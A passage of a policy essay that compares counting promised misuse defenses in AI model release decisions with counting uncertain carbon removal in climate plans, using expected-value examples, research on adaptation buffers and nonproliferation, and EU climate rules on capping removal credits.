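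Discounting is one of the main causes of deterrence in the climate models, but it has little effect over such a short timescale. At 5% a year, a cost six months away is discounted by only about 2%, whereas the $200 removal in 2070 was discounted to $23. If a developer prefers a defense six months away to a precaution now, competition or optimism is a likelier explanation. A promise due within months is also easier to check. The people who made it will probably still be in their jobs, and reviewers will know whether it was kept before they have to judge many more releases.

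But a short timescale leaves little room for delay. A three-month delay hardly matters to a removal plant due in 2050, but it uses up more than half of a five-month head start. Many defenses can't be put in place that quickly anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that power grids and water systems sometimes run unpatched software for years or decades, because they can't stop for an update, need an old program to work with other equipment, or depend on a vendor that has gone out of business.

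Meanwhile, the attacks that defenders must prepare for keep improving. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

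### Defenses that need the model, and rivals who don't wait

Some defenses against AI misuse need access to the capability that creates the danger, whereas people can build carbon-removal machines without burning more coal. Glasswing's members, for example, found flaws by using Mythos. If Anthropic had given nobody access to the model, many of those flaws would still have been there for users of GLM-5.3 to find when it came out.

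This is a good argument for giving the model to defenders, but a much weaker one for giving it to everybody, because Glasswing worked without a public release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach differential access and notes that it favored a few major technology companies. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never get an invitation.

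A developer's safeguards can also hinder defenders, because attackers and defenders make similar requests when looking for flaws. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) takes the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. The article is an opinion piece about one incident, but it describes a benefit of open release that has no counterpart in carbon emissions.

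The other difference is how much restraint achieves by itself. Cutting a country's emissions by a million tonnes helps even if no one else acts (although some of its industry may move abroad), whereas holding back a model may achieve little because another developer may soon release something similar. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3. Axios reported in August 2026 that Chinese developers were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases over security risks. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer restrict such capabilities to benign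 users.

So in many cases waiting only gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on how they use it. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide can replace cutting a tonne of emissions, at least in a carbon budget, but a patching program can't replace the delay it needs to finish. The stronger the program, the more defenders gain from each extra month of delay. Until the patching is done, the program is therefore a reason to delay release rather than to release sooner.

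How much one developer's restraint matters also depends on its position. A company well ahead of its rivals determines when a capability first appears, and one that publishes weights can determine when everybody has it. Sometimes another developer would release the capability anyway, but both companies also have a strong incentive to believe this.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner (2025) makes the most developed proposal for using that time. Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner starts from the falling cost of reaching any given level of ability, and contrasts it with the rising cost of training the best model. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can monitor the few companies at the frontier, but would find it much harder to stop the spread of a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack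 the US power grid. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny for the traces in the soil.

Toner concludes that society should treat the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available as an adaptation buffer, in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software before attackers can get similar models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and work on vaccines that cover many pathogens. Toner claims no expertise in either field and offers these ideas as sketches.

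Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays its end. Researchers can also help by predicting dangerous abilities sooner, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps novices, so that preparation can start earlier.

Toner warns that all this may not be enough. The buffer may be too short, the changes may be too difficult, or somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances". With a gap of 4 to 7 months, this warning deserves more weight than it did when Toner wrote it, because a few months is enough to patch a browser but probably not to train the staff of every water company.

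Toner's strategy relies on people finishing defensive work before a capability becomes widely available. When the capability first appears, most of that work has only been promised. A company that hosts a model with good safeguards may still have some of the buffer left, and can restrict access if the work runs late. Publishing the weights ends the buffer, so any defenses unfinished by then come too late for that release.

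### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists altogether. They would release technology widely when it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it when it favors attackers and could cause catastrophe. They argue that AI often favors attackers, at least in biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered virus multiplies while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Defenders of a power grid have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one they missed. They accept that the balance differs for frequently updated software such as Chrome.

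They also give a historical example of a promised defense that never arrived. In the 1980s the United States started the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Despite heavy investment, nobody could make a shield that missiles couldn't get through.

Their plan has three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, with licenses, inspections and perhaps chips that report their location. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft by terrorists and by their own staff, though they think protection against a superpower's spies is implausible. Developers would build in safeguards against misuse and check who their customers are. They also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, because published weights are "irreversibly proliferated".

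Toner and Hendrycks et al. disagree mostly about whether controlling chips controls what terrorists can do. Hendrycks et al. cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its performance. Toner replies that the amount of computing needed for any particular ability keeps falling. Both are right about the figures they use, but Toner's matter more for a release decision because a terrorist doesn't need the best model of the year. Toner's argument is strongest over several years, though. It is weak evidence that a ban would fail to keep a virology model from novices for the next twelve months, and Toner also supports some delay.

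Nonproliferation, which means restricting a model before anybody can misuse it, also relies partly on promises. A decision not to publish weights works immediately, but much of the rest doesn't exist yet, including the international ban and most of the chip tracking. A developer who releases a model assuming that export controls will keep the necessary chips from terrorists is relying on a promised defense.

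### Resilience and the cost of delay

The case for resilience begins with defenses that already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email looks like any other email. The malicious part is the page it links to, which the model never sees, so a model can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing ordinary ones too. Mail scanners and lists of dangerous websites work better. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by the risk it adds to what people can already do, given existing defenses. In 2024 they judged that open models that find software flaws added little risk. That judgment is out of date now that models can build complete attacks, but the method is still sound.

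In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan rely more on history. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person can match, and they became mainly defensive tools because defenders also had them, spent money on them, and had better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the wider history of internet security was rough, and that 15-year-olds could at one time bring down major websites.

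The fuzzer example shows that a tool with an obvious use for attackers can end up protecting people, so rebound isn't inevitable. It is less reassuring about the models of 2026, because a fuzzer typically finds a crash that a skilled person then has to turn into an attack. Mythos and GLM-5.3 can do much of that work themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about schools, hospitals and small government agencies, and consider Glasswing important but insufficient.

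Their 2024 argument relies on defenses that work now. The 2026 argument relies partly on investment that governments have yet to make, and that part is a promise. In 2024 they had already written that defenses outside the model impose "a great cost on the rest of society", and that developers have a moral duty to bear some of it, although no law requires them to.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from AI Futures Notes, argues that delaying a release can itself be dangerous, because the company can keep using the model internally. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on February 24, and four months later the public still didn't have it. If a company uses such a model to build its successor, the most dangerous step may happen where no outsider can see it. The public falls behind, power concentrates in a few companies, and fewer people learn what the technology can do.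 The post recommends against delaying public deployment unless the company also slows development and internal use.

Much of the post concerns AI systems seizing power, but it also covers misuse. Its author thinks delaying releases probably reduces misuse in the short term, has unclear effects over one to five years, and is likely to be harmful after that. Wider access brings in more defenders, and gradual releases let society see what is coming. The author concedes that the opposite strategy, in which companies hold back enough to give defenders the largest possible advantage, might be best for preventing misuse. But it would be expensive and require discipline, and a sudden jump in public capabilities could then catch everyone unprepared. The post presents its views as tentative, and its author suspects that the biggest downside of releasing models is that it helps other developers catch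 up.

The claim about more defenders relies on a promised defense, because those defenders can only start after the release. The argument about internal use needs no such promise, because a reviewer can ask today whether a company that calls a model too dangerous for the public is using it to build the next one. The post's examples of delay are mostly models that a company hosts and can withdraw, so its conclusion doesn't carry over easily to published weights.

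### When the comparison is strong, weak or reversed

The comparison with carbon removal is strongest when a developer takes a step it can't undo and relies on a slow defense that other people control. Suppose a company publishes the weights of an expert-level virology model because governments plan to develop a universal flu vaccine. The vaccine may take many years, its developers don't need that model to be public, and nobody can recall the copies if the program fails. If no rival is close to releasing a similar model, withholding the weights would also have made a real difference. The case for counting the vaccine would be even weaker if several other developers were counting it too, since a vaccine campaign has limited doses and staff.

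The climate comparison is weak when the developer can reverse the decision quickly, or when waiting would have changed little. For example, a company might offer a hosted model that finds software flaws while a patching program is due to finish in six weeks. If the program runs late, the company can restrict access. Waiting would change little if attackers can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards. Most of the exposure then exists with or without the new release, so little is lost if the promised defense persuades the developer not to wait.

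The comparison reverses when withholding access keeps the defense from arriving. Glasswing is the clearest example, because more access let defenders find more flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Caution about promised defenses would have been a mistake there if it had stopped Anthropic from sharing the model at all. A release to the general public reverses the comparison only if it meets two further conditions. The defenders who matter must be people whom a limited program can't reach, such as thousands of small hospitals and volunteer maintainers, and they must be able to find flaws, fix them and install the patches faster than attackers can exploit the flaws. Fuzzers seem to have met both conditions over several years. GLM-5.3 plainly gave defenders a cheap way to find flaws, but patches are installed slowly, so it is doubtful that defenders were faster than attackers.

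## Working out how much a promised defense should count

Climate modelers have tested whether carbon removal should get credit in proportion to its chance of working, and found that even a small chance of failure can eliminate nearly all of the credit. A reviewer who thinks a misuse defense has an 80% chance of arriving may therefore be too generous in giving it 80% of the credit it would deserve if it already worked.

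### What a 20% chance of failure does to a climate plan

Grant and colleagues used an integrated assessment model, TIAM-Grantham, to find the cheapest ways to stay within two carbon budgets for 2018 to 2100. A budget of 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide gives a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to about 1.75°C, and one of 1,170 billion tonnes gives the same chance for 2°C. The researchers left out 1.5°C because they wanted to compare plans with and without carbon removal, and that target is very hard to reach without it.

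They first ran the model in the usual way, with its plans accounting from the start for whether removal would be available. In the cheapest 1.75°C plan with removal, the world emits 28.6 billion tonnes in 2030. Without removal, it can emit only 12.1 billion. To meet that limit, the world would have to install 930 gigawatts of renewable power a year instead of 330, and costs would peak in the mid-2030s at 5 to 6% of GDP. These figures use a discount rate of 5%. At 1%, the gap is smaller, but 2030 emissions are still nearly twice as high with removal as without it.

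Then they made removal uncertain. In this version, planners don't learn until after 2030 whether large-scale removal will work, and must stay within the budget either way. The model finds the plan with the lowest average cost across both futures. If removal has a 20% chance of failing, proportional credit would put emissions in 2030 at about 25 billion tonnes, four-fifths of the way from the plan without removal to the plan with it. The cheapest plan emits about 12 billion, almost the same as if removal did not exist. In Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021), the same researchers report that even a 10% chance of failure raises the cut by 2030 from 30% to 70%.

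In the model, if the world emits 28.6 billion tonnes in 2030 and then learns that carbon removal has failed, no path stays within the 1.75°C budget. Planners who must meet the budget whether or not removal works therefore have to stay close to the no-removal path until they know if it works, however unlikely failure is.

The 2°C budget is 370 billion tonnes larger, so planners who wrongly relied on removal can still make up for it with faster and more expensive cuts later. They can therefore weigh the expense of failure against its probability, and it makes sense to rely on removal somewhat more. In the cases that Grant and colleagues studied, a 20% chance of failure called for 3 to 17 billion tonnes of extra cuts in 2030, with 17 billion for the 1.75°C budget.

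The 1.75°C result depends on treating the budget as a hard limit. Governments often miss climate targets, and the damage grows gradually as they miss by more. If the model had let planners exceed the budget slightly and put a price on the damage, they would probably have hedged less. Other studies still support hedging. *The policy implications of an uncertain carbon dioxide removal potential* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) replaced the simple success or failure of removal with a range of estimates from an expert survey. High uncertainty then justified cutting 2030 emissions by an additional 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

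Bindl, Edwards and Cui (2025), in *Risks of relying on uncertain carbon dioxide removal in climate policy*, used a different model, GCAM, with a 2°C target. When planners expected a lot of removal, they hardly phased out fossil fuels before mid-century. If the removal then proved infeasible, the rushed transition increased the value of stranded assets, such as power stations that close early, by 38%. Climate Action Lab's *Mattie and Morgan's research highlights the risks* summarizes the resulting advice, which is to keep early expectations of removal low but invest in it early.

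Grant and colleagues also modeled a case in which removal is always promised within ten years. Each decade, planners assume it will arrive in the next one, and it never does. The world exceeds the 1.75°C budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, which adds about 0.3°C of warming. In the opposite case, planners cut emissions as if removal will never come, and it then succeeds. If they still cut emissions as planned, removal takes 825 billion tonnes out of the air and warming in 2100 is only about 1.2°C. This costs 20% more than the plan without removal.

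### An illustrative release decision

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model before a defense is ready faces a similar choice. The following example is invented, with benefits and harms in billions of dollars. Suppose a company could publish the weights of a model that finds software flaws. The model would be useful for $N$ years and bring society a benefit of $b$ a year. It would also cause harm of $h_0$ a year without better patching, or $h_1$ a year with it. The better patching arrives after $T$ years with probability $p$, and otherwise never does.

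If the company releases the model now, society has $T$ years without the defense and $N - T$ years with it, provided that the defense arrives. If it doesn't, all $N$ years are unprotected. The expected value is

$$\text{release now} = p\,[T(b-h_0) + (N-T)(b-h_1)] + (1-p)\,N(b-h_0).$$

The company could instead wait, and release the model only if the defense arrives. Society then gets nothing from the model for the first $T$ years, or ever if the defense fails:

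$$\text{wait} = p\,(N-T)(b-h_1).$$

The protected years appear in both lines, so they cancel out when we subtract the second from the first:

$$\text{release now} - \text{wait} = (b-h_0)\,[(1-p)N + pT].$$

The term in square brackets is the average number of years the model would be public without the defense. The other factor, $b - h_0$, is what society gains or loses in each of those years.

Suppose a model is useful for 10 years and brings a benefit of 3 a year, with harm of 5 a year before the defense arrives and 1 a year after. The defense has an 80% chance of arriving after 2 years and otherwise never arrives. If the model is released now, it spends an average of 3.6 years unprotected, at a net loss of 2 a year. Releasing now is therefore worth 5.6 on average, which is 7.2 less than the 12.8 from waiting for the defense.

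A developer could truthfully say that the expected benefits of releasing now exceed the expected harms, because 5.6 is more than zero. But this claim compares releasing now with never releasing the model. Compared with waiting, releasing now gives up more than half of the value society could have had.

The harm that remains once the defense works, $h_1$, does not appear in the formula. The chance that the defense arrives and its arrival date affect the size of the difference, but not its sign. Releasing now beats waiting only if $b$ is greater than $h_0$, which means that the release would have been worthwhile without any defense. In this simple case, a promised defense therefore deserves no credit in the choice between releasing now and waiting, however good or likely it is.

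| Change to the example | Release now | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 12.8 | −7.2 |
| Defense cuts harm only to 2 a year | −0.8 | 6.4 | −7.2 |
| Defense takes 5 years | −4.0 | 8.0 | −12.0 |
| Defense has a 60% chance of arriving | −0.8 | 9.6 | −10.4 |
| Defense is certain to arrive | 12.0 | 16.0 | −4.0 |

Even a defense that is certain to arrive in two years doesn't justify releasing the model today, because society would still go through two avoidable bad years. The probability and the date matter much more if the only alternative is never to release. In the original example, releasing now is worse than never releasing if the chance of the defense is below 62.5%, or if the defense takes more than three years and nine months to arrive.

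Of society's average loss of 7.2, 3.2 comes from the two-year wait when the defense does arrive, and 4 comes from the chance that it never arrives and the model stays in circulation. A company that hosts the model can avoid most of the second loss. Releasing the model now and withdrawing it after two years if the defense has not appeared is worth 8.8, only 4 less than waiting. This assumes that the company would withdraw a popular product and that withdrawing it would end the harm.

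### If the release brings the defense sooner

The simple case assumes that the defense arrives at the same time whatever the developer does. But a release might help build the defense, for example by letting thousands of volunteers look for flaws in software that a small program would never reach.

Suppose releasing the model raises the chance that the defense arrives from 80% to 95% and brings it forward from two years to one. Releasing now is then worth 14.2 and waiting is still worth 12.8, so releasing now is better. Both improvements are necessary in this example. If only the probability rises, releasing now is worth 10.4, and if only the date improves, it is worth 8.8. Even if the defense would take only one year, the chance that it arrives would have to be above 91% for releasing now to be better than waiting.

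A developer who makes this argument needs evidence that the release would cause a change of that size. The developer also has to compare the release with a third option, giving the model to defenders first. If this limited access had the same effect on the defense as a full release, and caused no harm of its own, it would be worth 17.1. Even if it achieved only half the improvement in both probability and timing, it would be worth 14.9, slightly more than releasing the model to everyone.

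*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this option with a game in which an AI lab decides when a defender and an attacker each get a new model. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the same flaw and turn it into a working attack, or work backwards from the patch. Since the attacker has fewer steps, giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help the defender much. When both moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender's losses hardly changed.

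Giving Mythos to the defender while the attacker still had the older Claude Opus 4.6 cut the defender's losses by more than a quarter. When the two sides competed over two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. For each new model, giving the defender some head start was best in 80 to 95% of the simulations.

The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of days. GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates from published test results while playing five expert "personas". Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on what delay costs a lab, so they tried a range of values and picked one. They call the conversion into calendar time approximate.

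A release could also make defense harder. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning about a technology by using it more widely from learning by letting time pass. Wider use can reveal dangers but may be impossible to reverse, while waiting keeps open the option of stopping but delays the benefits. In an extension of the model, people can also use the time to reduce the danger, which is assumed to get no easier, and possibly harder, as the technology spreads. On that assumption, an early release could lower $p$ instead of raising it.

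Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend limiting how fast a technology can scale up, with regulators adjusting the limit as they learn more. For a model that finds software flaws, this could mean adding users in groups and checking how fast each group patches its flaws before adding the next. The example above leaves out this option because it allows only a full release or none.

### If a rival will release anyway

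Now suppose that another company will publish an equal model in half a year, whatever the first company does. The first company's decision then affects society only during those six months. Releasing now causes a loss of 2 a year for half a year, so the difference between releasing now and waiting shrinks from 7.2 to 1.

Releasing now is still worth 5.6, but waiting is now worth only 6.6. The rival's release removes most of the advantage of waiting, because the model will be public before the defense is ready. A coming rival release therefore makes an early release less harmful, but in this example releasing early is still worse than waiting.

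Half a year is a realistic interval for hacking skills, since it falls within the gap that AISI measured between open-weight and closed models. The 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated is about as long as that whole gap, and their game leaves out competition between labs. A company with only a four-month lead could not provide a head start that long. AISI also cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

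The estimate must therefore include the probability that the rival releases. If there is a 50% chance that it does so after six months, and otherwise no rival appears, the expected loss from going first is 4.1. Two developers may also each decide that going first causes society a loss of only 1 because they believe the other is about to release. If both would in fact have waited, whichever goes first causes the full loss of 7.2.

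It is also unclear what counts as an equal model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares groups of people by how long they would need to find an adequate substitute if a developer withheld its model. In Commey's illustrative figures, a sophisticated attacker such as a state agency takes about 1.05 years on average, and an ordinary defender takes about 1.43 years. If each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment, the share of group $i$ still without one after $t$ years is

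$$e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is one divided by the average time. After a year, 39% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. Releasing the model would therefore do more for the defenders than for those attackers, if it is equally useful to both.

But many criminals can't steal a model or build their own, so a public release gives them all of the new capability. A reviewer who hears that "attackers will have this anyway" should ask which attackers. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, which is no obstacle for a government but probably is for a lone criminal or a small hospital. A smaller model with the same skills would therefore create a new risk even after Kimi K3's release.

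Commey also shows why a long head start can achieve little. Suppose defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers need three months on average to get a similar model elsewhere. If the developer gives defenders exclusive access for a year, the chance that protection comes first is only 11%. Even an unlimited head start would barely raise that chance, because attackers can get a similar model without the developer releasing its own.

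### When nobody knows the numbers

The formula requires less information than it seems to. If no rival release is coming and the release doesn't affect the defense, a reviewer choosing between releasing now and waiting needs to know only whether the benefit exceeds the harm without the defense. However, that harm is often the least certain number in the formula.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates expected annual deaths from attacks in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. In one scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the central estimate rises from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year. The 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000, a roughly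 250-fold spread. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work reached a central estimate of 8,000, with a similarly wide range.

A reviewer could go wrong by putting the central estimate into the formula. Suppose the undefended harm in the software example has a 90% chance of being 1 a year and a 10% chance of being 41. The most likely value is 1, which is less than the benefit of 3, so releasing now looks sensible. But the average harm is 5, as in the original example, and waiting beats releasing now by 7.2. This often happens with risk estimates that have a long upper tail. If Righetti's range follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape when someone multiplies several uncertain factors, the average is about four times the central estimate.

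The harm that remains after a defense is just as hard to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

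These are real counterparts of $h_0$ and $h_1$, but a developer can't simply copy them into a release argument. The safeguards included a legal requirement that synthetic DNA companies screen customers and orders, and protection against jailbreaking on models whose weights stay private. A developer who publishes weights gives up the jailbreaking protection and can't count its share of the reduction.

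Forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. Most of those in the study did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on predictions for a randomized trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. The median forecast was 27%, and the result was 5%. Most of the forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak. Doing well on a written test is evidently different from succeeding in a laboratory, and the harm estimate should rely more on laboratory success.

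One way to handle uncertain inputs is to try many combinations of values and count how often each policy is best. Commey did this for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, and giving defenders a head start before publication was best in 31.3%. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18.3%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions was best in 6.8%.

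These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey narrowed the input ranges, keeping control won 7.7% of the time, compared with 32.3% with wider ones, so a developer could get a favorable answer by choosing the ranges. It is more useful to find the value at which the decision changes, such as the 91% probability required of the defense in the earlier example, and ask whether there is evidence that the real value is above or below it.

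The benefit needs the same scrutiny. It has to be the benefit to everyone, but a developer may naturally think of its own revenue. Commey points out that this can bias the decision for or against release. A company that sells access to a hosted model profits from keeping it closed, and a company that wants its model to become a standard profits from publishing it, while any misuse harms other people.

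### Catastrophes, and defenses that fail together

The option with the higher average value can also carry a risk of disaster. In the original example, releasing now is worth 12 if the defense arrives and −20 if it doesn't, while waiting is worth 16 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting is better in both cases, so a reviewer doesn't need to consider attitudes to risk. The choice is harder when the release speeds up the defense. Releasing then has the higher average, 14.2 against 12.8, but also a 5% chance of losing 20, whereas waiting can't do worse than zero.

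Grant and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding a penalty for cost variation to their model, so that planners tried harder to avoid expensive outcomes. Financial analysts also look separately at the worst outcomes. *Why cost reduction alone cannot deliver bankable carbon dioxide removal* describes a version of this called carbon-at-risk, which estimates how far the carbon actually stored could fall short of the amount a seller has contracted to remove. A release review could likewise report the harm in the worst 5% of cases alongside the average.

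Even that isn't enough for some harms. Adding up ten years of benefits and harms assumes that good years can make up for bad ones, which makes little sense for an engineered pandemic. A pandemic is closer to the 1.75°C budget, where a wrong bet made the target unreachable. If a reviewer sets a limit on catastrophic risk for every release, the release has to stay under that limit even if the defense never arrives, so a 95% chance of the defense counts no more than a 60% chance.

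A developer may try to make failure less likely by relying on several defenses. Suppose two defenses each have an 80% chance of arriving, and either would be enough to reduce the harm. If they are independent, both fail only 4% of the time, and releasing now is worth 10.7 instead of the 5.6 it is worth with one defense. But the two may depend on the same volunteers or the same government budget. If there is a 10% chance that a single problem stops both, and each still has an 80% chance overall, both fail about 11% of the time and the release is worth 8.4. If they always succeed or fail together, the second defense adds nothing and the release is still worth 5.6.

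A chain of steps works differently because every step must succeed. If finding the flaws, writing the patches and installing them each have an independent 80% chance of happening on time, the whole defense has only a 51% chance. Releasing now is then worth −3.6, which is worse than never releasing the model. A shared cause would improve the odds here, because the steps would more often succeed together.

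It is worse if the defense tends to fail when the danger is greatest. Merikanto, Schaber and colleagues (2023), in *Betting on CDR under uncertain climate sensitivity is bad climate policy*, consider a version of this for carbon removal, in which the world relies on removal and also discovers that the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected. In software, a flood of newly discovered flaws could overwhelm the people writing patches while giving attackers more to exploit.

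Suppose that, in the example, the undefended harm is 4.25 a year in futures where the patching arrives and 8 a year in futures where it doesn't. The average is still 5, and the patching still has an 80% chance of arriving. But releasing now is worth 0.8 instead of 5.6, while waiting is still worth 12.8. Commey's model leaves out shocks that hit several groups at once, as does a reviewer who multiplies separate estimates of harm and failure.

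## Rules for granting credit

An estimate of what a promised defense is worth can go wrong in many ways, and the people making it often want a particular answer. Climate policymakers have the same problem with carbon removal, and they have tried or proposed rules that limit how much a promised removal can count, so that less depends on forecasts. Some of these rules are now law, some are still proposals, and one failed completely. Most of them can be adapted to AI release.

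### Separate targets

At a United Nations environment meeting in Nairobi in March 2019, the American and Saudi delegations objected to wording meant to establish that geoengineering is no substitute for faster emission cuts. They wanted carbon removal to be an alternative to cuts. The same year, researchers at Lancaster proposed that governments set separate targets and timetables for cutting emissions and removing carbon, so that extra removal would not make up for missing cuts. They had discussed the future of removal with 80 people from nine countries, and every discussion group either suggested such a separation or broadly supported it.

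The researchers used farming to explain the difference. Farmers who only have to reach net zero can store more carbon in their soil and keep producing as much beef as before. If they also have a target for cutting emissions, they have to meet it first, for instance by raising fewer cattle. That frees land, which they can use to remove still more carbon.

Ampah and colleagues propose that governments require cuts and near-term removals at the same time, so that the removal industry can grow before the cuts are finished. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023), in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, give a hypothetical example in which the EU aims to cut emissions by 55% by 2030 and also to remove 50 million tonnes permanently. They recommend fixed targets only for the short and medium term, because nobody knows yet what mix of cuts and removals will be best in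 2050.

The EU has not followed this advice for 2040. *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026) sets a single target, a 90% cut in net emissions from 1990 levels. If forests and soils absorb much less carbon than planned, the Commission can propose lowering the target by up to the size of the shortfall. It must also ensure that the shortfall is not "at the expense of other economic sectors", so industry would not have to make up for carbon lost in a forest fire. A failed removal could therefore weaken the target, whereas separate targets would leave the required emission cuts unchanged.

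An AI developer can also set a limit on the risk a release may add, given the defenses that already work, and a separate goal for building new defenses, such as bringing automatic patching to 2,000 small hospitals by June. The patching would count only once it had measurably lowered the risk, so beating the goal would not by itself entitle the developer to add more risk.

### Caps on how much may count

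For 2030, the EU lets at most 225 million tonnes of removals count toward its target of a 55% net cut, so emissions themselves have to fall by about 53%. Sweden's 2017 climate framework aims for net zero by 2045 and requires emissions within the country to fall by at least 85% from 1990 levels. The other 15% can come from what Sweden calls supplementary measures, including extra carbon uptake by forests, bioenergy with carbon capture, and emission cuts that Sweden pays for abroad. In 2023, according to Höglund and colleagues, the Science Based Targets initiative's voluntary net zero standard required companies to cut emissions by at least 90% and let them use removals only for the rest.

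The law for 2040 has no such limit on removals and refers only to their "realistic contribution". It does cap international credits, which pay for climate projects in other countries, at 5% of the EU's 1990 emissions, starting in 2036.

A cap limits the damage from a broken promise. If all of Sweden's supplementary measures failed but it made its required cuts, its emissions would still be 85% lower. A cap also avoids arguing over which emissions are too hard to eliminate. Höglund and colleagues note that net zero pledges don't clearly define these emissions, so a company can claim that most of its own are unavoidable. It is too early to say how well the Swedish and EU caps will work, because none of their target dates has arrived.

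For a promised misuse defense, the cap should normally be zero. In the simple case of the earlier formula, such a defense earns no credit in the choice between releasing now and waiting. A cap above zero makes more sense for outside defenses that already work, because tests can overrate them. Reviewers might let these defenses reduce the estimated risk by at most a quarter. In the hospital example, patching cut the model's uplift from $200 million to $100 million, which just met the threshold. With the cap, reviewers would put the uplift at $150 million and reject the release. The quarter is arbitrary, and the climate percentages don't help in choosing a better number.

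### Credit after delivery

The EU's emissions trading system covers about 40% of the bloc's emissions. Companies need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the supply of allowances shrinks each year. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed bringing carbon removal into this system. It would create 250 million extra allowances, auction them between 2031 and 2040, and use the money to buy 250 million tonnes of removal. It would pay sellers only when they delivered certified tonnes.

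Paying on delivery protects public money but does less to protect the atmosphere. The auctions must fund the removals, so companies could use the extra allowances before anyone had removed the matching carbon. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal calls these allowances "guaranteed additional emission space", although the removals are not guaranteed. Carbon Gap's *Reaction paper* (2026) notes that the proposal commits the Commission to auctioning 250 million allowances but not explicitly to obtaining 250 million tonnes of removal. Carbon Gap is a nonprofit that promotes removal, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate this weakness.

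The money may also run out. If the auctions raise too little, the Commission can sell another 10 million allowances. The income from 260 million allowances would then have to pay for 250 million tonnes of removal, which is enough only if a tonne costs on average at most 4% more than an allowance. If removal cost twice as much as an allowance, the Commission could afford only 130 million tonnes, and 120 million of the extra allowances would not be matched by any removal. The supply of removals is also uncertain. The plan requires bioenergy with carbon capture and direct air capture to remove an average of 25 million tonnes a year in Europe, but in 2025 they removed only about half a million tonnes worldwide.

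The proposal also gives companies some credit for plans. From 2031, companies that qualify for free allowances would get 80% of them once authorities approved their investment plans, and the other 20% only after showing that they had cut emissions, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). The Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, and EU leaders hope for a deal by the end of March 2027.

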